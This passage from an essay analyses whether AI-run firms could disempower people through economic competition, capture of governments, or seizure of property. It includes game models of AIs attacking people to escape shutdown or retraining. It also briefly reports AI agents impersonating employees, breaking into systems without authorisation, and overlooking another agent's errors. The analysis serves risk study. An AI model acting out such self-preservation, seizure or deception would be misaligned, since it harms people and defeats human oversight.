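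The formula for people's share partly supports him. If people spend half their income while everybody else reinvests 99%, their share falls to 32% of what it was by the time the economy has grown just tenfold. Most of the damage from high spending therefore comes early. But once people's incomes have grown and they reinvest 95%, they lose very little more, unless the faster-growing firms have used their lead to gain something permanent, such as control of an army or the power to rewrite property law.

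Slow decisions are a different kind of disadvantage, because they need not matter less as the economy grows. If check-ins with people reduce a firm's growth from 25% to 20% a year, a competitor that starts at the same size and has no check-ins will be 1.5 times as large after 10 years and 7.7 times as large after 50. A board could avoid this by reviewing a fixed number of decisions each month, since its work would not grow with the firm, but not if it insisted on approving every contract.

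Christiano asked why the efficient group should gain influence faster than people who care about human welfare but also invest. Critch answered that anybody who wants influence will find it easiest to copy the group or invest in it, which spreads its methods. He also thought that groups with identical, simple goals cooperate more easily than groups with mixed ones. Christiano was not convinced. He argued that if American and Chinese factories making the same product shared their methods to raise production, the American ones would make less money than rivals that charged for theirs, and competition would remove the firms that shared.

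Critch pointed out that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both benefited. That is plausible, but if the deal raises both firms' profits and the firms still pay their shareholders, the shareholders get richer too, so the deal does not explain how they lose their claim.

Shulman objected that a handful of governments hold most of the world's economic and military power, and that they regulate companies for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that the firms were about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. Shulman thought that AI that reliably helped its user and did not lie would remove most of the risk. Critch still put the chance of a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single AI. Both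 figures are personal judgements that don't rest on a model.

The two sides rely on different assumptions. Critch's argument works only if human review slows firms down enough to lose them customers, unsupervised AI drifts from its owners' wishes, and boards and governments keep failing to agree. For his scenario to end as he describes, people must also be unable to take back control once they notice. Christiano and Shulman's argument works only if AI agents hand over what they hold when their owners ask, even after years without supervision, and if property and governments survive until then. The owners must also be patient. The economist Robin Hanson similarly remarked that the plan of Shulman's space travellers takes a lot of foresight and self-control.

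### Races that an agreement cannot stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, separates two problems that discussions of competition often treat as one. In some races, everybody would prefer to slow down. The boards' game is one of these races, and an agreement with a credible penalty solves it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier.

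An agreement does not help against a competitor that likes the race. Carlsmith calls such competitors "locusts" and imagines AI systems that value growth and consuming resources for their own sake. Suppose one of the two boards wanted only the fastest possible company. It would not regret losing its check-ins, so the other board could offer it nothing in exchange for keeping them. A penalty would work only if it slowed that company's growth, for instance by taking away its chips or permits.

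Shulman's argument implies that agents with good values can compete even with locusts by copying whatever the locusts do and spending the proceeds differently later. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from Christiano, and lists ways it could fail. Locusts might gain speed by burning resources that others want to keep. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or steal. They may also have to protect "frail biological humans", who need food, air and water every day, even if the firms they own postpone dividends for 20 years. This vulnerability is a stronger reason to expect the early disadvantage Critch describes than the cost of supporting people in a rich economy.

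How much locusts could take depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80%, and concluded that ignoring locusts would mean losing roughly 20% of the future's value. For firms on Earth, courts and police currently do most of the defending. Carlsmith thinks the best outcomes would require people to prevent or restrain locust-like AI, but he finds this frightening too, because an authority strong enough to do it could become a tyranny or halt progress.

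Competition among AI systems might also produce cooperation without any such authority. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, points out that plankton compete fiercely in the same ocean yet remain very diverse. When one species does very well, others gain by evolving ways to counter it. Millidge thinks human kindness and fairness also arose from competition, since groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. AI agents could cooperate even better than people if they could remember every past deal and read each other's code. Other AIs would have good reason to unite against one that cared only about growth.

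Millidge names conditions for this, including roughly equal power, repeated dealings and trade that benefits both sides, but people might not meet them. A person whose work adds almost nothing to output has little to offer a coalition of AI-run firms and little power to punish one that cheats her. Commenters on the talk raised the same doubt, and one compared the result to companies today, which keep agreements and build reputations with each other without anybody valuing a company for its own sake. AI-run firms could therefore cooperate in an orderly economy that leaves people out. To have a place in it, people would need to bring something that the firms either cannot take from them or cannot do without, such as legal ownership that the firms continue to respect.

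## Could AI-run firms capture governments and other institutions?

No AI-run firm has captured a government, and those that exist today have little money for lobbying. The worry is that such firms could later produce much of a country's output and pay much of its tax. Politicians would then have more reason to please the firms and less to please anyone else, even if elections and courts continued as before. How far this went would depend on how early people used their legal powers and on whom the AI systems in government and business obeyed.

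### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work and thought. A king who ruined his peasants lost his taxes and his army, even if the peasants could not vote. This dependence on people protects them, but it is easy to overlook because every society has had it. AI could remove it one job at a time, even if no AI system sought power.

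People influence the economy as workers and as customers. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and firms make what people want largely because wages give people money to spend. If AI-run firms did most of the work, people who owned nothing would lose both kinds of influence.

Citizens also supply the state with tax revenue, security forces and the staff of its legal system. Soldiers and police matter because they can refuse orders. A president who tells 1,000 police officers to fire on a crowd needs most of them to obey, and some may have relatives in it, whereas using 1,000 armed drones requires only the few people who control the software. Judges and clerks can delay an unlawful order or tell a journalist about it.

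Culture has also depended on people, because an ideology that told its followers to stop working or having children would soon run out of followers. AI systems could keep producing books, videos and online companions that promoted such an ideology, however badly its followers were doing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an otherwise sceptical essay, accepts this point but expects people to keep choosing what they watch and read, and to copy those who visibly flourish. Kulveit replies that culture also shapes what people want, which makes their choices a weak defence against it.

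### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce each other. A company that replaces its staff with AI can spend the savings on campaigns for looser rules and on media that make automation look inevitable. Looser rules then let it replace more people. Voters who wanted to protect jobs would have to work through parties and media that the same companies increasingly funded.

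The outcome depends on how strong these links are. Suppose AI takes away 10 of people's 100 points of economic influence. Each point they lose in the economy costs them *k* points of political influence, and each political point they lose costs them another *k* in the economy. Their total economic loss is then

10 ÷ (1 − k²)

If *k* is 0.5, a 10-point loss grows to about 13 points. If it is 0.9, the loss grows to about 53, and if it is 1 or more, the losses continue until nothing is left. Nobody has measured *k*. The link could also work the other way, because people who lose income may vote for redistribution. If they won back half, the 10-point loss would shrink to 5.

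### Tax revenue

Governments still depend heavily on taxing wages. The OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) reports that in the average member country of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, social security contributions supplied 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023 and personal income tax another 23.7%. Some of that 49.2% comes from dividends, rents and pensions. In 15 of the 29 countries that gave the OECD a breakdown, employees' pay accounted for between 60% and 80% of personal income tax. If the same range applied to the average country, taxes on labour would make up roughly 40% to 45% of all tax revenue, compared with 11.9% from corporate income tax.

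There is no sign yet of tax revenue shifting away from wages. In 2024, social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 countries with data, and the OECD found that labour taxes drove total revenue to a record high. The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026) reports that taxes took 35.1% of the cost of employing an average single worker in 2025, the most since 2016.

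A shift in income from wages to profits could give firms influence over the government even if the state stayed solvent. Suppose a country's income is $100 billion, of which $60 billion is wages and $40 billion is profits. The government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, so it collects $24 billion, three quarters of it from wages. If AI then cuts wages to $20 billion and profits rise to $80 billion, revenue falls to $18 billion. The government can restore the $24 billion by raising the tax on profits to 22.5%, but three quarters of its revenue then comes from firms. If ten firms of equal size earned all the profits, each would pay 7.5% of the government's revenue, and a minister would probably listen if one of them threatened to leave, whereas a single worker's threat to emigrate would have no such effect.

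The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument but doubts that people's influence depends so much on the taxes they pay. He points to the 47% of Americans who, Mitt Romney said, paid no income tax. They could still vote, and Romney lost the 2012 election. Politicians also court pensioners, who do little paid work. Mowshowitz thinks people's influence rests more on their ability to strike, rebel or not turn up for work. AI would weaken that influence even if the tax system stayed the same.

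### Lobbying and expertise

Kulveit and colleagues use the tobacco industry as an example of lobbying. For decades, cigarette companies paid for research and publicity that cast doubt on whether smoking was harmful. Major studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950, but England did not ban smoking in enclosed public places until 2007. Lobbying was not the only reason for the delay, since millions of voters smoked.

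Companies have an advantage in lobbying because a single company can gain a lot from a rule that costs each voter very little. If a rule would cost 10 million people $5 each and earn one firm $50 million, the firm could sensibly spend millions to get it passed, while few people would spend even an hour opposing it to save $5. AI makes it cheaper for the firm to draft amendments and write to every legislator. But it could help voters even more, because objecting would become worthwhile if an agent could read every draft law for a few cents. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. This would work only if the AI were loyal to its user rather than to the company that supplied it.

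There is little direct evidence about lobbying by AI-run firms. In the closest case, the Stockholm café's AI manager, Mona, wrote to licensing officials under employees' names. An agent that did this on a large scale could make one firm's opinion look like that of thousands of voters. In Zhang and Shang's experiment, agents traded votes for access to puzzles, though only with one another.

Firms could also gain influence through the advice politicians receive. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. If a model drafts a 2,000-page finance bill and five officials have a week to check it, they could easily miss a clause that favours the model's supplier. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* welcomes such advice as long as the AI is well aligned, because human politicians can be selfish and incompetent. Officials would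 still need a way to tell whether the AI is well aligned.

### Dependence on suppliers

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI laboratories to sell their systems to nearly every company and state, and to take a share of their earnings. A government that ran its hospitals and tax collection on one supplier's AI would find it hard to switch. If switching cost $300 million, the supplier could overcharge by about $30 million a year over a ten-year contract before the government would save money by leaving. Instead of overcharging, the supplier could ask for a favour, such as a weaker safety rule.

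Britain's Post Office shows how hard it can be to question or replace such a system, even without AI. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 local post office operators in cases that relied on Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the state-owned Post Office. Faults in the software had created false shortfalls. When Parliament passed an Act in 2024 to quash hundreds of the convictions, the Post Office was still using Horizon because its replacement was late. The case is evidence of dependence rather than capture, because Fujitsu was not trying to control the government. However, a supplier that wanted political influence could exploit the same dependence.

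### Competition between countries

Countries may offer low taxes and light rules to attract AI-run firms, as Argentina hopes to do with its bill on automated companies. Suppose two countries each host firms with total profits of $1 billion and tax them at 25%, so each collects $250 million. One cuts its rate to 15%, all the firms move there, and it collects $300 million while the other gets nothing. The other then matches the 15% rate, and half the firms move back. Each country now has as many firms as before but collects only $150 million.

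Competition for ordinary companies has been less damaging than this. The average corporate tax rate fell from 28.0% in 2000 to 21.7% in 2019 and then held roughly steady, according to OECD figures reported by RegFollower. But Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026) reports that corporate tax rose from 12.3% of all tax revenue in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, on average across 135 jurisdictions, including many outside the OECD. Governments therefore came to rely more on companies for revenue even as rates fell.

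AI-run firms could be more mobile than ordinary ones because they have no staff to relocate. A firm that consists mainly of software might change countries in a day, but data centres, power stations and most customers cannot move. A government with many data centres or customers in its territory could therefore still make demands, whereas a small country with neither could offer little except low taxes and light rules. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI to pay its people an income might fall behind countries that did not.

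### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine compare a government funded mainly by AI profits to a rentier state, which gets most of its money from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people. A government that taxes workers gains revenue from building schools because educated workers earn more, whereas an oil state receives its oil revenue even if its people are uneducated. Drago and Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", in which powerful organisations lose their financial reason to invest in people.

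Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun if governments came to rely on AI companies for revenue as much as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5% in the average OECD country in 2022.

But oil money does not always lead governments to neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, public services expanded and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for "token taxes"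 on AI, includes Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend money on their people when they fear a revolt, as in Oman. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could spot nearly every threat early and use drones against an uprising. They also point out that oil states have a reason to develop other industries, because oil runs out, and that they still need people as soldiers and officials. AI would not run out, and it could take over those jobs too.

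But the comparison with oil is weak in other respects. A ruler can control an oil-producing country's income by holding a few oilfields and a port, whereas one person would find it harder to seize an AI industry with several competing companies. Ordinary people can also do more with AI than with crude oil. Someone who has lost her job could rent an AI agent to start a business or challenge a tax bill, even if her own labour was worth little.

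### Norway

Norway had been a stable democracy for decades when it found oil. Drago and Laine quote the economist Steinar Holden, who says it also had efficient officials, little corruption and a critical press. Norway saved oil money in a public fund that is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already strongly democratic avoided the harm. This is encouraging for democracies that expect large revenues from AI.

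However, Norway has always needed its citizens' work. About 70% of state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and people still staff the army, courts and oil platforms. So while Norway is good evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, it is weak evidence about a state that could manage without that work.

Norway also taxes oil companies' profits at 78%. It can do this because anybody who wants Norwegian oil has to come to Norway, whereas an AI-run software company could leave more easily. Even with high tax rates, revenue from one industry is unsteady. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* reports that Norway's total tax revenue fell by 1.4% of GDP in 2024 because corporate tax receipts dropped.

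### A company that governed

The East India Company began as a trading firm and became a government. Elizabeth I gave it a charter in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1765, eight years after the company's army won the Battle of Plassey, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The local ruler kept his title, but the company had the money and the soldiers. It also had influence in London, where many members of Parliament owned its shares.

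Parliament took control in stages. When the company ran short of cash in 1772 and asked for a loan, Parliament used the opportunity to pass the Regulating Act of 1773, which limited the company's independence. An Act of 1784 put its political decisions under a government board, and later Acts ended its trading monopolies. After many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, the Crown took over its army and territories, including Bengal, which the company had governed for most of a century.

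The British state won against the East India Company because only Parliament could renew the company's charter, and the company relied on the Royal Navy for protection and the Treasury for financial rescue. AI-run firms that needed licences, chips and electricity would be open to similar pressure, unless the government could not function without their software. Unlike the company, a firm with automated security would have no soldiers who might rebel.

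The takeover gave no power to the people of Bengal, who had no vote in Parliament before or after it. So a government can regain control of a firm without giving power to the people the firm has ruled.

### Can people act in time?

States can still tax, police and dissolve firms that AIs manage. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a legal form for AI called the "A-corp", answers the worry about disempowerment by pointing out that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that governments could tax AI systems' income at more than 50% and give the money to people. It also argues that people can deal with a gradual problem as it develops, because they will come to understand it better and will have AI to help them.

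One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that politicians already leave obviously harmful systems in place when their own incentives are bad. The history of tobacco partly supports this. Governments did eventually act, but they always had enough officials who could work without the industry's help.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. A shortage of chips or a public backlash could give governments several years to write rules and train inspectors. A war could also slow progress, but it might lead a government to hand more of its work to AI suppliers.

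Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) objects that AI systems would have to collude against people to disempower them. One person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but societies rarely unite to exploit ordinary people. AI systems in China and America are unlikely to unite either, and cheap copies of models such as DeepSeek should keep ownership spread out. Mowshowitz replies that competitive pressure is enough without collusion, as in Critch's production web.

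Wide ownership would still help, but a family that lived on its shares would depend on the state more than it does now. Another of Kulveit's co-authors pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can earn more money, whereas somebody who lives on investments may starve if the state stops protecting those investments.

### Who would be in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that unless AI is misaligned, power is more likely to end up with a few people than with none, because profits would go to the human owners of capital. Like Shulman, the essay predicts that truthful AI advisers would warn presidents and the heads of AI companies, and it argues that these people would be few enough to reach a deal. Its guess is that all of humanity losing power despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned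 AI.

Other estimates vary widely. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions through AI as a tail risk, an unlikely but severe outcome. Mowshowitz regards gradual disempowerment as the default outcome unless something worse happens first. All of these are personal judgements. For people with no shares or public office, it might make little difference whether the courts served AI-run firms or their few owners.

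Kulveit doubts that even those dozen people would stay in charge. Britain's tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king has hardly any say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. A president could similarly end up signing whatever the government's AI systems had decided. The comparison is imperfect because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II fled the country. David Duvenaud, another co-author, gives a more peaceful example in an interview with Robert Wiblin. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the wealth that industry created went to others.

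Leaders might also see what was coming and accept it. One co-author imagines somebody who agrees to let an AI take over after a hundred years of being rich and powerful. Leaders who refused such a bargain might lose to rivals who took it. This reply doesn't depend on leaders getting bad advice, but it does depend on their caring little about what happens after them.

Aligned AI could greatly strengthen oversight. Human auditors might check 1 in 100 of a ministry's contracts, while an AI auditor could read them all. But Kulveit asks whom such systems would obey. If a government's AI systems obeyed the president, the country would move towards a personal dictatorship, while elected leaders might become figureheads if the systems served the state as an institution. Constitutions deal with a similar problem today by giving parliaments, courts and auditors their own staff. Giving each its own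 AI might work too, provided the systems came from more than one supplier.

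## Would AI-run firms respect property and law made by people?

AI-run firms would have a selfish reason to respect people's property as long as they would lose more than they gained by taking it. Today, most of that loss would come from punishment by courts and police. If the firms became too strong for courts and police to restrain, people's safety would depend on how much the firms valued trading with them and how much robbing people would damage trust among the firms. Neither protection is certain to last. Owners could also lose much of their wealth without anyone breaking the law.

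### One law for everyone

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Robin Hanson argues that people should judge future robots, including AI systems, as they would judge the people of a country they had to move to. They would want neighbours who paid well for their skills, sold them good things cheaply and did not rob them. Few would look for a country whose people were short, stupid and sickly, or choose one by how its people answered a survey about their values.

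Hanson argues that people should want robots to be as capable as possible at first, when the robots would be trading partners. Once robots far surpassed them, people would be more like retirees choosing a country to live in, with few skills to offer and mainly needing the locals to leave their savings alone. He expects those savings to buy people a comfortable place in a very rich economy, provided that the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people.

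Hanson states this as a condition and does not explain why the robots would meet it. One possible reason is that AI-run firms would need property law to deal with one another. A firm that pays for chips in advance has to trust that it will get either the chips or its money back. If firms could take people's property without punishment, they might begin to doubt that the law would protect their own.

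Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, quote a historical example in which seizing one group's property hurt everybody's trade. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Once it had imprisoned a merchant, his foreign lenders could not recover their money, so foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The Inquisition carried on anyway, because the people harmed could not stop it.

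Hanson's retirees also have protections that people might lack among AI-run firms. They can usually vote somewhere, and many have working children who would object if the state took their pensions. Hanson concedes that people have reason to dislike newcomers who compete for the same crowded goods, such as hiking trails. With AI-run firms, those goods would be land and electricity, so even honest firms could price people out of them, as in Korinek's model.

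A commenter on the post asked why engineers who could make robots value obeying the law would not also give them other good values. Hanson's proposal is therefore an alternative to alignment only if the robots would obey the law out of self-interest.

### When would seizure pay?

Suppose total output is 100 and people hold claims to 10 of it, so AI-run firms that keep the law get 90. If the firms try to seize everything, they succeed with probability 0.8 and get nothing if they fail. The attempt costs them 15 either way. On average it yields 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65, which is less than 90, so they keep the law.

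Later, the firms run more of the economy and its security. An attempt at seizure now succeeds with a probability of 0.99 and costs only 2, so its expected return is 97, which is more than the firms get by complying. But if breaking the law also makes the firms trust each other less, they have to guard their property and demand payment in advance from one another. If that costs them 10, seizure returns only 87 and they comply again.

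More generally, the firms do best to keep the law while people's claims are smaller than

100 × (1 − q) + c + t

where *q* is the chance of success, *c* is the cost of the attempt and *t* is the cost of lost trust.

| | Chance of success | Cost of attempt | Lost trust | Claims are safe below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| Later | 99% | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Later, with lost trust | 99% | 2 | 10 | 13 |

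In the last row, people with claims to 10 keep them, but people with claims to 15 lose everything, because the firms gain more by seizing a larger claim. The firms also might not need to attack. In the middle row, they could demand 7 of people's 10, and people might agree rather than risk losing all of it.

This calculation treats the firms as a single decision-maker, but each firm decides for itself. Suppose there are 20 equal firms, and people have a claim of 0.5 on each. One firm stops paying and gains 0.5. If trust falls in proportion, the 20 firms together lose 0.5, but the firm that stopped paying loses only a twentieth of that, or 0.025. It therefore gains by cheating unless the others punish it, for instance by refusing it credit. So a shared law protects people only if firms punish theft from a person as readily as theft from another firm.

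### Giving AI something to lose

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, consider AI systems that have their own goals and are strong enough to threaten people but not to win a conflict easily. The law treats such a system as property, and its owner has good reason to replace a system that shares 40% of the owner's goals with one that shares 80%. The system can expect the police and the government to side with the owner, so it has a motive to act first, against people in general and not only its owner.

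One model treats the relationship between AIs and people as a game in which each side can leave the other alone or attack. Attacking means trying to permanently remove the other side's power. For people, this includes shutting down or retraining the AIs.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, people 0 |
| AIs leave people alone | AIs 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

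The game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the boards' choice about check-ins. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on attackers having the advantage. Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because they already expect people to shut them down.

A ban on deleting AIs would help only in some cases. If people still make the AIs work for them but the ban moves 1,500 from people to AIs, the AIs get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting. People get 3,500 by using the AIs and 3,000 by leaving them alone, so neither side wants to change. But if attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such arrangement works. The AIs need more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer using the AIs to leaving them alone, but there is only 3,999 to divide. The ban also leaves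 people worse off for as long as they keep it, so the AIs would expect people to abandon it.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract between humans and AIs never to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, such as trading computing power for a vaccine design. In the model, each deal gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 deals, each side has 5,001, which is more than it could get from an attack.

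This calculation counts a deal in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each deal is worth a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth only

3 ÷ (1 − δ)

which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. Suppose an AI thinks that after every deal there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will cancel its rights and shut it down. It can then expect to earn only 3,000 from trade, so it does better to attack.

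Even if trading is worth more than attacking, both sides might still attack because each fears that the other will attack while it is still trading. How confident each side must be that the other won't attack before it chooses to trade depends on how much trade it expects.

| Deals each side expects | Value of trading | Chance of the other side trading must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
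| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could dominate weak AIs, so giving up that option by granting them rights would be a believable sign that people meant to keep trading.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study which found that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. But neither case involved one side rapidly becoming far stronger than the other. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily with each other.

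The game fits AI agents better than it fits AI-run firms. A company can already own property and sue, so an AI-run firm has plenty to lose, but the agent that manages it does not. If Steve broke a contract, Skyfall AI would have to pay. In 2026, AI laboratories' agents broke into outside computer systems without authorisation, which shows that an agent may cross legal boundaries while pursuing a task. But those agents had no customers, assets or credit rating to lose, so the break-ins are weak evidence of whether a firm that had them would do the same.

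### Promises that a growing side cannot make

If AI-run firms are likely to grow stronger, people may not be able to rely on the promises those firms make today. The firms might sincerely offer to keep paying people 10 a year, but nothing would force them to keep paying once they could take everything with little loss to themselves. This is a commitment problem, in which a side that expects to gain power cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. The political scientist Robert Powell used the idea to explain wars between states in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), one of the works that Salib and Goldstein's approach builds on.

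Suppose people can still close the AI-run firms today, leaving an economy that produces 6 a year. If they keep the firms open, they get 10 a year for 10 years, after which the firms are strong enough to cut this to 3 a year.

| What happens | People's total over 50 years |
|---|---|
| The firms pay 10 every year | 500 |
| People close the firms now | 300 |
| The firms cut the payment to 3 after 10 years | 220 |

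The firms and the people would both prefer the first outcome to closure. But the people expect the firms to cut the payment, so they close the firms, and output falls from 100 a year to 6.

The firms could avoid this by paying more while people are still strong. If they paid 20 a year for the first 10 years, people would get 320 in total and would do better to leave the firms open. People would have to spend the extra money or keep it somewhere the firms could not seize it. This fails if the change comes too fast. If the firms will be strong enough after a single year, then even if they handed over their entire output of 100 in that year, people would get only 247 over the 50 years. Peaceful bargains are therefore hardest to reach when power shifts quickly compared with what the rising side can pay in advance.

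Salib and Goldstein accept that this problem undermines a simple ban on deleting AIs, but argue that contracts avoid it by making both sides richer. Mutual gain is not enough by itself, because keeping the firms open in the example also makes both sides richer, and people still close them. Trade solves the problem only if the stronger side keeps wanting something from the weaker one, which gives it a continuing reason to respect the law.

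Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal fails if human work loses its value to AIs. AIs would still have a reason to buy land or power stations from people, but only until people had none left to sell. As with wages, much depends on what the AIs are short of. If chips are scarce, an AI could pay people to look after its servers, but if energy is scarce, its best choice may be to take the power stations and let people starve.

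The treatment of foreign companies and residents gives some reason to hope that AI-run firms would respect people's property. Salib and Goldstein point out that both groups often have secure property without full political rights, because a government that taxed them into ruin would lose the benefits of their presence. People could be in a similar position in an economy of AI-run firms. But this security is weaker when the property would keep its value without its owner. For example, the foreign oil companies whose property Mexico took over in 1938 could not remove their wells.

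Giving AIs rights might also make the eventual conflict worse, because an AI that can own property can buy chips or weapons. Salib and Goldstein think this risk is worth taking, since in their model the alternative is to fight now. But people might have some chance of winning now and none after the AIs have spent 20 years getting richer. Salib and Goldstein suggest several ways to keep the two sides balanced, including a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. In the seizure example, if such a system destroyed 15 of the 100 that the firms hoped to take, the limit below which people's claims were safe would rise from 3 to about 18. This deterrent would work only if the firms believed people would use it and had no way to disable it first.

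### A separate law for machines

AI-run firms might also keep strict property law among themselves but stop applying it to people. If they robbed only people, lenders could still trust firms to repay each other. Suppose this reduced the cost of lost trust in the seizure example from 10 to 2. Seizing everything would then yield 95, and the firms would no longer have a reason to respect people's property.

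People have enforced property rights among themselves while denying them to others. In the southern United States before the Civil War, courts enforced contracts between white merchants, while the law treated enslaved people as property that banks accepted as security for loans. This did not destroy trust between merchants and lenders. So the fact that powerful parties need property law is weak evidence that they will extend it to everybody.

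A separate law for people's property would be harder to create if that property were thoroughly mixed with the firms' own. Suppose a bank has borrowed from both people and AI-run firms on identical terms. If a court cancels only the bank's debts to people, the firms that lent to it have to decide whether the next ruling might affect them. Many firms might also belong to funds that people own in part, and those funds might own other funds. The firms would have to untangle these layers of ownership before they could take people's share without taking one another's.

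AI-run firms might also respect people's property to protect their own. A firm that is strong today may one day be as weak compared with newer AI as people are compared with it. Suppose it could take $1 million from people, has $50 million of its own, and sees a 20% chance of falling behind. If robbing people led newer firms to rob it once it was weak, its expected loss would be $10 million, ten times its gain. It would do better under a law that protected anyone who was weak. But this reason holds only if newer firms would treat the robbery as a precedent. They could instead settle on a rule that protects every AI-run firm, however outdated, but not people.

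Another commenter on Hanson's post argued that a shared law would have to include ways of preventing centralised power. A single firm or alliance that owned nearly everything would have few equals whose trust it could lose. Hanson's condition therefore protects people most when there are many independent AI-run firms. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player, which would be realistic if the AIs were copies with the same goals. In that case, people could not rely on the firms' need for law among themselves. People's safety would depend on what they could still trade and how much damage they could do in a fight.

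### Losing wealth legally

Owners could lose most of their wealth even if every court did its job. This would matter most to people whose wages had collapsed and who lived on income from capital. The losses could come in several ways:

- A company has 100 shares worth $1 each, and a family owns 10 of them. The AI managers sell 100 new shares to a friendly firm for 50 cents each. The company is now worth $150 and has 200 shares, so the family's holding falls from $10 to $7.50. This is called dilution.
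- An investment earns 5% a year, but the manager takes 2 percentage points of that as a fee. After 50 years, the owner has 38% of what she would have had without the fee.
- An adviser persuades an owner to exchange everything she has for assets worth 10% less. If this happens once every 10 years, she loses 41% in 50 years.

An owner who suffered all of these would end up with about 17% of the wealth she could have had. She might not notice, because her investments could still grow in dollar value while she lost most of her share of the economy.

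Wealthy people face the same risks today, and many stay wealthy. The protections they have don't require them to be stronger or cleverer than the people who manage their wealth. Most shareholders know very little about what their companies do, but companies still pay dividends, and people are happy to buy shares. The law in many countries gives shareholders the first chance to buy new shares, or lets them sue directors who sell shares too cheaply. Competition between fund managers also helps by keeping fees low. After 50 years, an owner whose fund charges 0.1% a year still has 95% of the wealth she would have had with no fees.

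But they require somebody to notice the problem and act for her. Accountants, journalists and rival investors do much of this work now. If AI agents took over their jobs, the owner's safety would depend on at least some of those agents being loyal to people like her. An adviser that ran on the same model as the company's managers might overlook their mistakes, as Seymour Cash did with Claudius. Advisers might also keep their fees high without agreeing with each other to do so, as pricing agents have done in experiments.

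A trustworthy adviser could therefore be worth far more than it cost. At a 5% annual return, $1 million would grow in 50 years to about $4.4 million in a fund that charged 2% a year, and to about $10.9 million if the adviser moved it to a fund that charged 0.1%.

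## Which rules could keep AI-run firms under human institutions?

People have strong legal control over an AI-run firm if they can find its owner and the firm has money to lose. Their control is much weaker if nobody knows who owns the firm, if it has nothing worth seizing, or if it can easily register in another country. Most proposals for new rules address one of these weaknesses. Each can fail, and strict versions could protect existing companies more than they protect people.

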